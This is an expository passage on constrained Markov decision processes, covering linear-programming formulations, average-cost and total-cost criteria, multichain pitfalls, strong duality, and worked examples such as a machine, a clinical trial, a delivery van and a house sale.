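If the budgets are too tight, the program is infeasible and the solver returns no policy. For example, if the machine starts in Repair and γ = 0.8, the Repair equation becomes x(repair) = 0.2 + 0.4x(fast). Since x(fast) can't be negative, x(repair) is at least 0.2, so no policy meets a budget of 1/7.

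Every policy gives a solution to the flow constraints, so if the solver still reports infeasibility after you delete the budgets, the data are wrong. Most likely, the transition probabilities out of some state do not add up to one. The program can't be unbounded, because the variables add up to one and the rewards are finite. A report of "unbounded" also points to a mistake, such as a missing flow equation.

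The joint test of several budgets measures by how much they fail, which a finding of infeasibility alone does not show. The test minimizes the overshoot z and is also a linear program, with z as an additional variable. It always has a solution, which gives a policy that comes as close as possible to meeting the budgets.

### How large the program becomes

With S states and A actions per state, the discounted program has SA variables, S flow equations and n budget constraints, plus the sign conditions on the variables. The program for a finite horizon H has SAH variables and SH flow equations. Each additional budget adds one constraint.

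The linear program becomes hard to solve when there are many states. Suppose an operator runs several machines like the one in the example and sets each speed separately. Each machine contributes three state-action pairs, so k machines have 3^k joint pairs and 2^k joint states. Ten machines give 59,049 variables and 1,024 flow equations, which is a routine size. Twenty give about 3.5 billion variables. Storing one number for each takes about 28 gigabytes, and the flow equations have about a trillion non-zero coefficients. The time to solve a linear program grows polynomially with its size, but here the size grows exponentially with the number of machines.

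The method also needs the transition probabilities. An algorithm that has to learn them from experience can estimate each one with a margin of error and solve for the most favourable probabilities within the margins. The problem is then no longer linear in the original variables, because the unknown probabilities multiply the unknown occupancies. Efroni and colleagues avoid this product by using the occupancy z_t(s,a,s′) of each triple of state, action and next state as the variable. The margin then becomes a linear condition, for instance that z_t(s,a,s′) is at most the upper limit on P(s′|s,a) times Σ_y z_t(s,a,y).

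Allowing for margins on the transition probabilities multiplies the number of variables by S, the number of states. With 100 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, the count rises from 100,000 to 10 million. The learner also has to solve the program repeatedly. Efroni and colleagues solve it before every episode, while Kalagarla and colleagues solve it again only once the learner has tried some state-action pair often enough to improve the estimates. Efroni and colleagues also analyze a variant that keeps the original number of variables by replacing the margins with a bonus for rarely tried actions. They expect even this smaller program to take too much computation when the state space is large.

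In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) name the linear program and the Lagrangian approach as the two standard ways to solve a CMDP. The Lagrangian approach adds each cost to the objective with a weight and then solves an ordinary MDP, for which dynamic programming works again. It needs far less memory than the linear program, and for large problems it is often the only practical option of the two.

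### Designing a clinical trial

An ordinary clinical trial with two treatments assigns about half of its patients to the worse one. A response-adaptive trial uses the results so far to assign more patients to the treatment that seems better, but it may end with too few patients on the other to tell whether the treatments differ. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes for Response-Adaptive Procedures in Clinical Trials* (Baas, Braaksma and Boucherie, 2024) formulates this trade-off as a finite-horizon CMDP.

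Each patient's outcome is a success or a failure. The state is the number of patients and the number of successes on each treatment so far. The patient numbers add up to the time, so the variables need no separate time index. The two actions assign the next patient to the control treatment with probability 0.95 and 0.05 respectively, so every assignment is random. The reward is the expected number of successes in the trial, averaged over a uniform prior on the two unknown success rates.

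The constraints apply to the final statistical test, Fisher's exact test at a significance level of 10%. The first limits the type I error, the probability that the test finds a difference when there is none. The second sets a minimum for the power, the probability that the test finds a difference when there is one. Both are probabilities of events in the final state, so the modeller can write each as a cost that is zero until the last step. The cost for power is negative because power has a lower limit.

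The type I error assumes that the treatments are equally good, whereas the objective allows them to differ, so the two expectations use different probabilities and cannot both be computed directly from a single occupancy measure. Baas and colleagues solve this by writing the probability of reaching a state as the product of two factors, one that depends only on the policy and one that depends only on the success rates. The policy's factor is the same under both assumptions, so they can compute the type I error with the objective's probabilities if they multiply the cost in each final state by the ratio of the success-rate factors under the two assumptions.

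In a trial with two patients, one on each treatment, each of the four possible results has probability 1/4 if the success rates are independent and uniform. If the treatments share one uniform rate, two successes and two failures each have probability 1/3, and each mixed result has probability 1/6. The ratio of the shared-rate probability to the independent-rate probability is therefore 4/3 when the results agree and 2/3 when they differ. After reweighting by this ratio, the problem is an ordinary finite-horizon CMDP. Its linear program has the form given above, and in states with zero occupancy the recovered policy assigns the patient to each treatment with probability 1/2.

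Because of the linear program's size, Baas and colleagues used the Lagrangian approach instead of solving it directly. There are about 1.5 million possible states for 75 patients and 70 million for 200. They searched over the Lagrange multipliers, running one backward pass of dynamic programming at each trial value. The search also gives an upper bound on the best possible result, so they could say how far their policy might be from optimal. If the constraints are impossible to meet, the bound falls without limit and the algorithm returns minus infinity.

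They compared the result with an earlier method, constrained randomized dynamic programming, which subtracts a penalty if either treatment gets fewer than 15% of the patients. In the table, the number of variables follows from the definition of the state, and the row for equal allocation follows from an average success rate of 1/2.

| | 75 patients | 200 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Variables in the linear program | 2.9 million | 139 million |
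| Limit on average type I error | 5% | 7% |
| Minimum average power | 60% | 77% |
| Expected successes, equal allocation | 37.5 | 100 |
| Expected successes, earlier method | 45.3 | 122 |
| Expected successes, CMDP | 46.9 | 128 |
| Computing time for the CMDP on a laptop | 7.44 s | 296.3 s |
| Largest possible shortfall from the optimum | 0.013% | 0.005% |

If the doctors knew the better treatment from the start and always used it, they could expect 50 successes among 75 patients. The CMDP policy closes three quarters of the gap between equal allocation and this ideal. It improves modestly on the earlier method, with 1.6 more successes among 75 patients and 6 more among 200. For 75 patients, the two methods had similar power, but estimates of the difference between the treatments were less accurate under the CMDP policy, which is unsurprising because no constraint limited the estimation error.

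When Baas and colleagues added such constraints, most of the advantage disappeared. One design constrained type I error and power, and also limited the error separately in 25 regions of possible success rates. For 200 patients, its expected number of successes was 123, compared with 122 for the earlier method, and it took about five hours to compute. Extra constraints add little computation when solving the linear program, but they add much more when searching over Lagrange multipliers instead.

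In a third application, the designers had prior information that favoured the new treatment, with an expected success rate of 0.6 against 0.3. A policy that relies on this information can do badly if the information is wrong, so they required the expected successes under a uniform prior to be at least a given fraction of the maximum. For 200 patients and prior information worth 10 patients, the strictest version of this constraint lowered the expected successes from 118 to 116, which seems a small loss for protection against a mistaken prior.

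The limits on type I error and power hold only on average over the prior, so the type I error at a particular success rate can exceed 5% even when the average is below it. Baas and colleagues chose the limits after trying several values and looking at the resulting error rates, so the limits were partly tuning parameters rather than fixed external requirements. The results are exact calculations within the model, and no patient has taken part in a trial of this design. The model also assumes that each patient's outcome is known before the next patient arrives, which rules out many diseases unless the state is extended to include patients whose results are pending.

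## Solving an average-cost problem

The linear program for the long-run average looks almost the same as the discounted one, and for the machine it is just as easy to solve. In other models, it can lead to a policy whose average cost is twice the budget. Whether this can happen depends on where the process can end up under a fixed policy, which did not matter under discounting.

### The average-cost program

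The unknown x(s,a) is now the long-run share of time that the process spends in the pair (s,a). Setting γ to 1 in the flow constraints removes the starting term, and the program becomes

maximize Σ_{s,a} r(s,a) x(s,a)

subject to

Σ_a x(s,a) = Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′) for every state s,

Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) = 1,

Σ_{s,a} c_i(s,a) x(s,a) ≤ d_i for i = 1, …, n,

x(s,a) ≥ 0 for every available pair (s,a).

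The equations for the states are called balance equations because they require the process to enter each state as often as it leaves it. Under discounting, the flow constraints forced the shares to add up to one. Here, adding up the balance equations gives only Σx = Σx, so one of them is redundant and the modeller has to write the normalization separately. Without it, the machine's linear program is unbounded, because slow running uses no budget and x(slow) can grow without limit.

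With a budget of 1/6 on the long-run share of repair, the machine's program is

maximize 3x(fast) + x(slow)

subject to

x(repair) = ½x(fast) (Repair)

x(fast) + x(slow) + x(repair) = 1 (normalization)

x(repair) ≤ 1/6 (budget)

with non-negative variables. The balance equation for Working reduces to the one for Repair. Substituting x(slow) = 1 − 1.5x(fast) turns the objective into 1 + 1.5x(fast), and the budget caps x(fast) at 1/3. The solution is

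x(fast) = 1/3, x(slow) = 1/2, x(repair) = 1/6,

with a reward of 1.5. The probability of running fast in Working is (1/3)/(5/6) = 2/5.

We can check this by following the machine from one repair to the next. A Working step ends in a breakdown with probability 2/5 × 1/2 = 1/5, so the machine works for five steps between repairs on average, two of them fast and three slow. The average cycle therefore lasts six steps and earns 2 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 9, or 1.5 per step, and one step in six is a repair.

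This program does not include the starting state. That is correct for the machine, because starting in Repair delays everything by one step, which does not affect the long-run average. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020) note in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* that if the model is unichain, the recovered policy x(s,a)/x(s) is optimal among all history-dependent policies, and its average reward and costs are the same from every starting state.

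The condition is there because one step of the discounted proof fails when γ = 1. That step used γ < 1 to show that a policy's state shares are the only solution of their equations. With γ = 1, the normalized solution is still unique if the policy has only one set of recurring states. If it has two such sets with no way between them, any weighted average of their state shares solves the equations, and the one the process produces depends on where it starts.

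### Unichain, weakly communicating and multichain models

Under a fixed stationary policy, the states form a Markov chain. A state is recurrent if the process is certain to return to it after a visit, and transient otherwise. Recurrent states fall into classes, and a process that enters a class never leaves it and keeps returning to every state in it. Models differ in how many recurrent classes a policy can create.

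| Class of model | Condition | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | every stationary policy keeps visiting every state, without a fixed rhythm | a machine that can break down at either speed |
| Unichain | every deterministic policy has exactly one recurrent class, possibly with transient states | the fast-or-slow machine, which never sees Repair again if it always runs slow |
| Weakly communicating | some policy leads from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good | two rooms joined by an open door |
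| Multichain | none | a robot above a slope too steep to climb |

Each class contains the one above it. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2026) uses "multichain" and "general" interchangeably, since every MDP meets the definition of multichain. MDPs that are not weakly communicating cause the trouble.

In the two-room example, a person can stay in either room forever, so the model is not unichain, but a wrong choice of room is always reversible. The slope example comes from *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026), which argues that essentially any real system with irrevocable decisions is multichain. The test for whether a model is weakly communicating uses a policy that gives every action a positive probability. Lee and Ryu point out that the exact probabilities don't affect which states are recurrent and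 which are transient. The model is weakly communicating if this policy has one recurrent class and no policy can stay outside that class forever. The robot fails the test because it can wait at the top indefinitely.

### Two states where no stationary policy is optimal

This example has two states, A and B. In each, the decision-maker can stay or move to the other state, and the move always succeeds. Staying in A earns 1 and costs 1, staying in B earns and costs nothing, and moving either way earns nothing and costs 1. The process starts in A, and the long-run average cost can be at most 1/2. Yu and colleagues work through an almost identical example in their paper on weakly communicating models.

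Every action except staying in B costs 1, so the budget requires the process to spend at least half its time staying in B. A solution to the linear program is to spend half the time staying in A and half staying in B, with no moves between them, for a reward of 1/2. The balance equations hold because the flows between the states are both zero.

The recovery formula then gives "stay" in both states. The process starts in A, so it stays there forever at an average cost of 1, which is twice the budget. The solver reports success, and its output shows no sign of the problem.

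No other stationary policy achieves this solution either. Suppose the policy leaves A with probability α and leaves B with probability β. If both are positive, the process spends some of its time moving. If it also spends at least half its time staying in B, it spends less than half staying in A, so the reward is below 1/2. If β = 0 and α is positive, the process ends up in B permanently and earns nothing. If α = 0, it never leaves A.

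For a given positive α, the best choice is β = α/(1+2α), which uses the budget exactly and earns

(1−α) / (2(1+α)).

The reward is 0.409 at α = 0.1, about 0.490 at α = 0.01 and about 0.499 at α = 0.001. It approaches 1/2 as the moves become rarer, but at α = 0 the average cost jumps from 1/2 to 1. Lee and Ryu show that such jumps can occur only at policies that give some action zero probability. A neural network whose output layer always gives every action positive probability can therefore get close to the optimum here but not reach it.

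A policy that changes with time does reach it. The policy leaves A with probability 1/2 at the first step, then never moves again. Half the runs remain in A, where they earn 1 and cost 1 per step, and the other half remain in B, where they earn and cost nothing. The expected average reward and cost are both exactly 1/2, because the first step's reward and cost don't affect the long-run averages.

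This is also possible without randomness. *On the Empirical State-Action Frequencies in Markov Decision Processes Under General Policies* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2005) gives a policy that alternates between the two states, spending one step in the first, two in the other, three in the first, and so on. After a million steps, the process has switched states about 1,400 times, or on 0.14% of steps, and the share of time spent in each state tends to 1/2.

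This fails if the stays grow too fast. If each stay is twice as long as the last, the share of time in A keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3 and has no limit. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) therefore defines the occupancy measure of such a policy as the set of all values to which its running shares keep returning. Singh and colleagues define the average reward by the lowest of these values and each average cost by the highest. Under their definition, the doubling policy has an average cost of 2/3, which exceeds the budget.

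### The points that stationary policies miss

The balance equations force the process to move from A to B as often as it moves back. Each solution is therefore determined by a, the share of time spent staying in A, and b, the share spent staying in B, and the two moves split the rest equally. In the (a, b) plane, the solutions fill the triangle with corners (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0). These corners correspond to always staying in A, always staying in B, and moving at every step.

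Starting in A, stationary policies achieve every point of this triangle except those strictly between (1,0) and (0,1). Points on that side leave no time for moves, so a stationary policy would have to divide its time between the two states without ever moving between them. The set of achievable points is not convex, because it contains both corners but not their midpoint. The budget requires b ≥ 1/2 and the reward is a, so the best point in the triangle is the missing midpoint (1/2, 1/2).

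Mannor and Tsitsiklis describe the general case. The solutions of the balance and normalization equations form a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. In a weakly communicating model, every point of the polytope is the long-run occupancy measure of some policy, whatever the starting state. Deterministic policies achieve the corners, and randomized stationary policies achieve the relative interior, the points not on any side. Some points on the sides need a random start or a policy that changes with time. For example, if the process above starts in A or B with equal probability, staying put gives the midpoint.

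Outside the unichain case, states with zero occupancy also need more care than they did under discounting, where the policy never visited them. With a budget of 0, the program for A and B assigns all the time to staying in B. The occupancy of A is then zero, so the recovery formula doesn't determine the action there. But the process starts in A, and choosing "stay" would keep it there forever at a cost of 1 per step. In every state with zero occupancy, the policy must therefore choose actions that lead to states with positive occupancy.

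### Strong duality without an optimal stationary policy

A Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one, in which the decision-maker maximizes reward − λ(cost − budget). For every λ, the best value of this problem is an upper bound on the constrained optimum. Strong duality means that the lowest of these bounds equals the optimum.

For unichain models, strong duality over stationary policies follows from the duality theorem of linear programming, because stationary policies achieve every solution of the program. In a weakly communicating model they cannot achieve every solution, and the set they do achieve need not be convex. Yu and colleagues nevertheless proved in 2026 that strong duality over stationary policies holds. Their theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a weakly communicating model and at least one feasible stationary policy, but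 not Slater's condition.

Let P be the polytope and K the set of occupancy measures that stationary policies achieve from the given start. The proof uses the fact that K lies inside P and contains P's relative interior and corners. Mannor and Tsitsiklis noted this in a remark, and Yu and colleagues prove it rigorously.

Take a point x in the relative interior of the polytope and recover a policy from it in the usual way. Every state-action pair that can have a positive share has one at x. Since the model is weakly communicating, some policy joins all the states that are not always transient into a single recurrent class. The recovered policy gives positive probability to every action the first policy uses in that class, so it also joins these states into a single recurrent class. Its state shares are therefore unique, and they must be those of x. Each corner of the polytope belongs to a deterministic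 policy, because the polytope consists of all weighted averages of the finitely many occupancy measures of deterministic policies, and a corner is not an average of other points.

The missing points do not change the optimal value. Let x* be the best point of P within the budget, and suppose first that some interior point costs less than the budget. Every point on the line segment between that point and x*, except perhaps x*, is then in the interior and within the budget. Stationary policies achieve all of these interior points, and the rewards at these points come arbitrarily close to the reward at x*.

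If no interior point of P has a cost below the budget d, then no point of P does. The feasible points therefore all have cost exactly d, so they form a face of P. A linear function attains its maximum over this face at a corner of P, which a deterministic policy achieves.

The remaining step concerns the upper bounds. For a fixed λ, the reward minus λ times the overshoot is linear in x, so its maximum over P is at a corner. K contains the corners, so the maximum over K is the same. Applying linear programming duality to P therefore gives the result for K as well.

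In the example with states A and B, staying in A is worth 1 − λ/2 with multiplier λ, and moving to B and staying there is worth λ/2. The larger of these values is smallest at λ = 1, where both are 1/2. Stationary policies can approach this value, so there is no duality gap even though no stationary policy is optimal. The two deterministic policies tie at λ = 1, but staying in A violates the constraint and moving to B gives an average reward of zero.

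The argument about interior points also gives a way to repair the solver's solution, by mixing it with a small weight of an interior point whose cost is strictly below the budget. For example, this point could come from a policy that spends 10% of its time staying in A, 80% staying in B and 10% moving. Giving it a weight of 1% and the solver's solution 99% yields a policy that leaves each state about once in a thousand visits. This policy earns 0.496 at a cost of 0.497 and works from either starting state.

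The theorem also implies that policies using the whole history cannot beat the value that stationary policies approach. Yu and colleagues use this result in an algorithm that learns an unknown model while controlling it. Over T steps, its total reward shortfall and total excess cost both grow roughly like T^{2/3}, improving on the best earlier bound of T^{3/4}. They acknowledge that this is worse than the √T rate known for unconstrained problems, and their algorithm assumes Slater's condition.

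They leave the multichain case open because their proof needs a policy that joins the states into one recurrent class, and a multichain model may have no such policy. Corners of the feasible set can also fail to match any policy from a given starting state. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give the simplest example, in which there are two states, no choice of action, and no way to leave either state. The balance equations allow any division of time between the two states, but the process spends all its time in the one where it starts.

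### The general program

For models that are not weakly communicating, the program has to account for how the process gets from its start to the places where it settles. The program of Hordijk and Kallenberg does this with a second set of variables, y(s,a). It keeps the objective, the balance equations and the budgets, and replaces the normalization by

Σ_a x(s,a) + Σ_a y(s,a) = μ(s) + Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) y(s′,a′) for every state s,

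with y(s,a) ≥ 0, where μ is the starting distribution. We can read y(s,a) as the expected number of times the process takes action a in state s before it settles. The right side is then everything that arrives in s, either at the start or from another state. On the left, x(s) is the part that settles in s and the y terms are the part that moves on. Adding these equations over all states makes the y terms cancel and leaves Σx = 1.

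*Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* gives an algorithm for finding an optimal policy in the general case, and conditions under which a stationary one is enough. Where the policy has to change with time, the change can be very simple. *Achieving Target State-Action Frequencies in Multichain Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* constructs a policy that follows one stationary policy at first and switches to another at a random time. Before the switch, the policy chooses actions in proportion to y(s,a), and afterwards in proportion to x(s,a). On each visit to s before the switch, it switches with probability

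x(s) / (x(s) + y(s)),

where y(s) = Σ_a y(s,a). The amount of probability that settles in each state is then x(s), and the balance equations keep it there.

For states A and B, starting in A, the program gives x = 1/2 for staying in each state, y = 1/2 for moving from A to B, and zero for all other variables. In A, the policy therefore switches with probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2 and then stays in A for good. Otherwise it moves to B, where y is zero, so it switches immediately and stays in B. This is the policy that leaves A with probability 1/2 at the first step and never afterwards.

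For S states and A actions, the general program has 2SA variables and 2S equations, so it is not much larger than the ordinary one. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (2020) reports that deriving optimal policies by Kallenberg's approach was considered intractable, and searches within a chosen set of stationary policies instead. The computational objection is weaker if the decision-maker accepts a policy that switches once. Such a policy needs only one bit of memory, to record whether the switch has happened. Adding that bit to the state makes the policy stationary in the larger model.

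### Reaching a goal while avoiding a hazard

In a reach-avoid problem, a controller steers a system towards a goal and must keep the probability of entering a dangerous region below a limit. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026) solve this problem with the general program in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems*. They assume that the system never leaves the goal or the dangerous region once it has entered. A reward of 1 per step in the goal then makes the long-run average reward equal to the probability of reaching the goal, and a cost of 1 per step in the dangerous region makes the average cost equal to the probability of entering that region.

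One of their examples has three states. In the starting state, the controller can wait or try. A try changes nothing with probability 0.9. Otherwise the system leaves the starting state and ends in danger with probability β or at the goal with probability 1−β. Suppose β is 0.2 and the probability of danger may not exceed 0.16. A stationary policy that tries with any positive probability will eventually leave the starting state, so it ends in danger with probability 0.2, which is above the limit. The only feasible stationary policy always waits and never reaches the goal.

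Suppose a controller decides once, at the start, to keep trying with probability 0.8 and otherwise to wait forever. It ends in danger with probability 0.16 and reaches the goal with probability 0.64. If the limit is set at β(1−β), the advantage over stationary policies approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

The same example shows that strong duality over stationary policies can fail in a multichain model. With multiplier λ, waiting has value 0.16λ and trying has value 0.8 − 0.04λ. The upper bound is lowest at λ = 4, where both values are 0.64, but the best feasible stationary policy earns 0. The theorem of Yu and colleagues therefore does not extend to every multichain model.

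Omidi and colleagues also computed an example with six states, in which the system had to stay out of danger with probability at least 0.85. The switching policy reached the goal with probability 0.537 and stayed safe with probability 0.85, the minimum allowed. The usual recovery formula, applied to the same solution, gave a stationary policy that stayed safe with probability 0.957 but reached the goal with probability only 0.383. These figures are exact, but they come from small models with known transition probabilities. Under a switching policy, the robot in the three-state example makes no attempt to reach the goal in a fifth of its runs, which some users would find hard to accept.

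### Limits on the average of each run

The policy that leaves A with probability 1/2 meets its budget only on average over many runs. In half of the runs, the process stays in A and its average cost is 1. A sample-path constraint, which applies to each run separately, rules this policy out.

In a weakly communicating model, such a constraint does not reduce the best attainable reward. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that for every point of the polytope, some policy makes the shares of time within a single run converge to that point with probability one. The probability that the shares are more than ε away after t steps is at most c₀exp(−c₁ε²t), for some positive constants c₀ and c₁. For A and B, the policy with ever longer stays has an average cost of 1/2 in every run. A policy with constant probabilities that leaves A with probability 0.01 also meets the limit in almost every run, because both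 states are in one recurrent class and random variation averages out over time.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis also prove a converse, with no assumption about the structure of the model. Under any policy, the probability that the shares in a run are far from the polytope falls exponentially with the length of the run. A decision-maker with a long but finite horizon can therefore gain little from a policy that depends on the time remaining.

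In multichain models, a limit on the expected average cost and a limit on the average cost of each run can lead to very different decisions. In the three-state example, the average cost of a run is 1 if the system ends in danger and 0 if it does not, so a limit of 0.16 on each run forbids any attempt, and the reward falls from 0.64 to 0. The equivalence that Ross and Varadarajan found for certain classes of MDP therefore cannot hold here. A requirement that disasters be rare should be expressed as a limit on the expectation.

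Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* shows that an expected limit can also conflict with Bellman's principle, which says that the rest of an optimal plan must itself be optimal from whatever state the process has reached. Suppose a company sends a contractor to the machine or to a site with no machine, each with probability 1/2, and limits the expected long-run share of repair to 1/6. The site without a machine earns and costs nothing. Always running the machine fast keeps it in Repair a third of the time, but the contractor can do this because the other site brings the expected share down to 1/6. A contractor who starts at the machine with the same limit may run it fast with probability at most 2/5. The right speed thus depends on a site that the contractor did not visit. If the limit instead applies to each run, the probability is 2/5 in both cases, and the expected reward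 over the two sites falls from 1 to 0.75.

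## Total-cost problems and infinite state spaces

Under the total-cost criterion, which has no discount weights, the occupancy x(s,a) is the expected number of times the process takes action a in state s before it reaches the end state. The flow constraints are

Σ_a x(s,a) = μ(s) + Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′) for every state s except the end state.

The reward and the costs are linear in x as before, and each budget D_i limits the raw total of cost i. The end state has no equation because the process stays there forever, so its equation would be x(end) = x(end) + 1, which no finite number satisfies.

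A discounted problem is the special case in which the process ends with probability 1−γ after each step. Every other transition probability is multiplied by γ, and the equations above are the discounted flow constraints divided by 1−γ.

### When the process may never end

The actions don't affect when a discounted process ends, so no policy can prolong it. Without discounting, some policies may prolong the process. For example, if the process ends at the machine's first breakdown, an operator who always runs the machine slow postpones the end forever, and x(slow) is infinite.

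The classical theory rules this out by assumption. *Trading Safety Versus Performance* (2015), a paper on deploying robot swarms, separates transient models, in which every policy has a finite expected number of visits to each state, from absorbing models, in which every policy has a finite expected lifetime. The two conditions are equivalent when there are finitely many states, but not when there are infinitely many. For example, a walker who steps to the right forever visits each position once and never stops. Robot missions usually end, which is one reason *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria* (2016) considers total cost the most appropriate criterion for many robotic tasks.

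### A flow that no policy produces

A van starts at a depot. It can deliver directly, which earns 10 and ends the trip, or it can join a ring road. On the ring road, each lap earns 1 from the advertising on its sides and burns one litre of fuel. Leaving the ring road ends the trip and earns nothing. The expected fuel use may be at most 4 litres. The linear program is

maximize 10x(direct) + x(lap)

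subject to

x(direct) + x(join) = 1 (depot)

x(lap) + x(leave) = x(join) + x(lap) (ring road)

x(lap) ≤ 4 (fuel)

with non-negative variables. The term x(lap) cancels in the ring-road equation, so the number of laps has nothing to do with whether the van ever joins. The solver returns x(direct) = 1 and x(lap) = 4, for a reward of 14. A van that always delivers directly drives no laps, so the policy recovered from this solution earns 10.

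No policy reaches 14, but some come close. For example, a van that joins with probability 0.01 and then drives 400 laps on average earns 9.9 + 4 = 13.9. If a barrier closes the junction and removes the action "join", the program's value is still 14, but the true value is 10.

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2023), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, call such solutions phantom measures. They prove that, in an absorbing model, every solution of the flow constraints is the occupancy measure of some policy plus a circulation, which is a flow that sustains itself without initial mass. The circulation can occupy only states that no policy reaches. In a finite absorbing model, deleting the unreachable states therefore removes every phantom measure. They also prove that an absorbing model has no phantom measures exactly when the solutions of the flow constraints are bounded.

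The van's model is not absorbing, because the van can circle for ever. If each lap instead ended the trip with probability 0.05, the ring-road equation would become 0.05x(lap) + x(leave) = x(join), which allows at most 20 laps per visit. The optimum would fall to 12, and a real policy would achieve it by joining with probability 1/5 and never leaving by choice.

### When the linear program is still right

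Dufour, Horiguchi and Piunovskiy (2012), in *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, showed that the linear-programming approach works without absorption for problems that minimize one non-negative cost under limits on others. They assume that the model is semicontinuous, which roughly means that costs can't jump up in the limit, and that the linear program has a feasible solution with finite cost. Some stationary policy then solves both the linear program and the control problem.

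Their method relies on the costs being non-negative. Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013), in a paper with the same main title, allow costs of either sign. For a finite set of actions they make two assumptions:

1. A single probability distribution over states gives positive probability to every set of states that a transition can reach with positive probability. This holds automatically when there are finitely or countably many states.
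2. If we keep the flow constraints, drop all budgets and minimize any one of the costs (or the negative of the reward), the minimum is finite.

Under these assumptions, if the constrained linear program has an optimal solution, the policy recovered from it is optimal and earns the program's value.

The argument is short when the occupancies are finite. The solution is the recovered policy's occupancy plus a circulation, and it still satisfies the flow constraints if we add any multiple of the circulation. If the circulation lowered one of the costs, adding it repeatedly would push that cost to minus infinity, which the second assumption forbids. Dropping the circulation therefore never worsens the objective or breaks a budget. The van example violates the second assumption because the reward from laps is unbounded without a fuel limit.

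*Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Total Expected Cost Criteria*, which treats routing problems, uses a simpler condition of the same kind. It requires every cost to be strictly positive, so a circulation increases every total cost.

Two of Dufour and Piunovskiy's examples show what happens without the assumptions. In the first, the process stays in one state for ever at zero cost and never enters the other states, which form an infinite line. The linear program sends one unit of flow along the line, from infinitely far back, and gives a cost of −1, although the true cost is 0. The second has a single decision state and actions numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Action a costs (1/2)^(a−1) and leads with that same probability to a state that gives a reward of 1 and returns the process to the start. Every stationary policy collects infinite costs and infinite rewards, so its total is undefined.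 A policy that uses each action once, in order, has a total of 0. Adding a zero-cost action "do nothing" as the limit of the others makes the action set compact, and a stationary policy is then optimal.

Their third example is a house sale. Each month a landlord receives an offer between £100,000 and £200,000, in steps of £20,000, and the offer moves by at most one step from month to month. The house costs £500 a month while empty. A tenant brings in a net £500 a month but blocks the sale. If the landlord looks for a tenant, one arrives with probability 0.2, and a tenant leaves each month with probability 0.66. The landlord maximizes the expected sale price, subject to an expected selling time of at most 24 months and expected net running costs of at most £10,000.

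This model is not absorbing, since the landlord can refuse every offer. It still passes the test because the price can't exceed £200,000, the time is at least one month, and waiting makes the running costs grow. The optimal policy accepts the two highest offers and refuses those of £120,000 and £140,000. It accepts £160,000 with probability 0.31, and at £100,000 it looks for a tenant with probability 0.82. The expected price is £167,100, and both budgets bind. If tenants arrived more readily than they left, a landlord could make money by never selling, so the minimum running cost would be minus infinity. The theorem would then not apply, even though the 24-month limit keeps the landlord's own problem bounded.

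Since the price and running costs are both in pounds, a separate budget for running costs is somewhat artificial. Dufour and Piunovskiy therefore also maximized the price minus these costs, keeping only the time limit. The landlord then expects to net £160,700, compared with £157,100 under the first policy.

### Infinitely many states

A queue with no limit on its length has countably infinitely many states, so its linear program has infinitely many variables. In that case, an optimal policy may not exist, even if the process ends quickly on average under every policy.

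In a model that Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau take from *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018), a player starts at level 0 and at each level can continue or cash in. Continuing from level i takes one step, then ends the game with probability 1/2 or leads to level i+1. Cashing in at level i makes the game last exactly 2^i more steps. If each step earns 1, cashing in at level n earns 3 − 2^(1−n) on average, so waiting one more level is always better. But a player who never cashes in earns only 2, so no policy attains the upper limit of 3.

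The model is absorbing, since no policy lasts more than three steps on average, but it is not *uniformly* absorbing. In a uniformly absorbing model, the expected time left after step n tends to zero at a common rate for all policies. Here, however large n is, the player who cashes in at level n has one expected step left after step n. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau prove that, when the action set is compact and transitions depend continuously on the action, the set of occupancy measures is compact exactly when the model is uniformly absorbing. Compactness would prevent the reward from escaping to infinity, which happens in this example. For uniformly absorbing models, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025) also show that mixtures of finitely many deterministic policies suffice.

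Eitan Altman's theory for countable state spaces uses two frameworks, which keep cost from escaping in different ways.

In the first, costs are bounded below. Under discounting, we can make every cost non-negative by adding a constant b, which raises each normalized total by b. Without discounting, the constant would add b times the lifetime, which depends on the policy, so the costs should already be non-negative. If a sequence of policies pushes some cost further and further out, the limiting policy avoids that cost and still meets the budgets. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, state the result for general spaces. If the action set is compact, transitions are continuous, and the costs are non-negative and lower semicontinuous, an optimal policy exists whenever a feasible one does. This result does not cover the player's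 game, because a reward of 1 per step is a cost of −1.

The second framework allows costs that are unbounded in both directions but requires a uniform Lyapunov function. This is a function w on the states such that, for every state s and action a,

1 + Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) w(s′) ≤ w(s),

where the sum leaves out the end state. Adding up the inequality along a run shows that the expected lifetime from s is at most w(s). If we replace the 1 by 1 + |c(s,a)|, w also bounds the total cost. The definition further requires the expected value of w at step n, counted as zero after the end, to vanish as n grows. The game shows why. The function w = 2^i + 2 at level i satisfies the inequality, but a player who never cashes in reaches level n with probability 2^(−n), so the expected value of w tends to 1.

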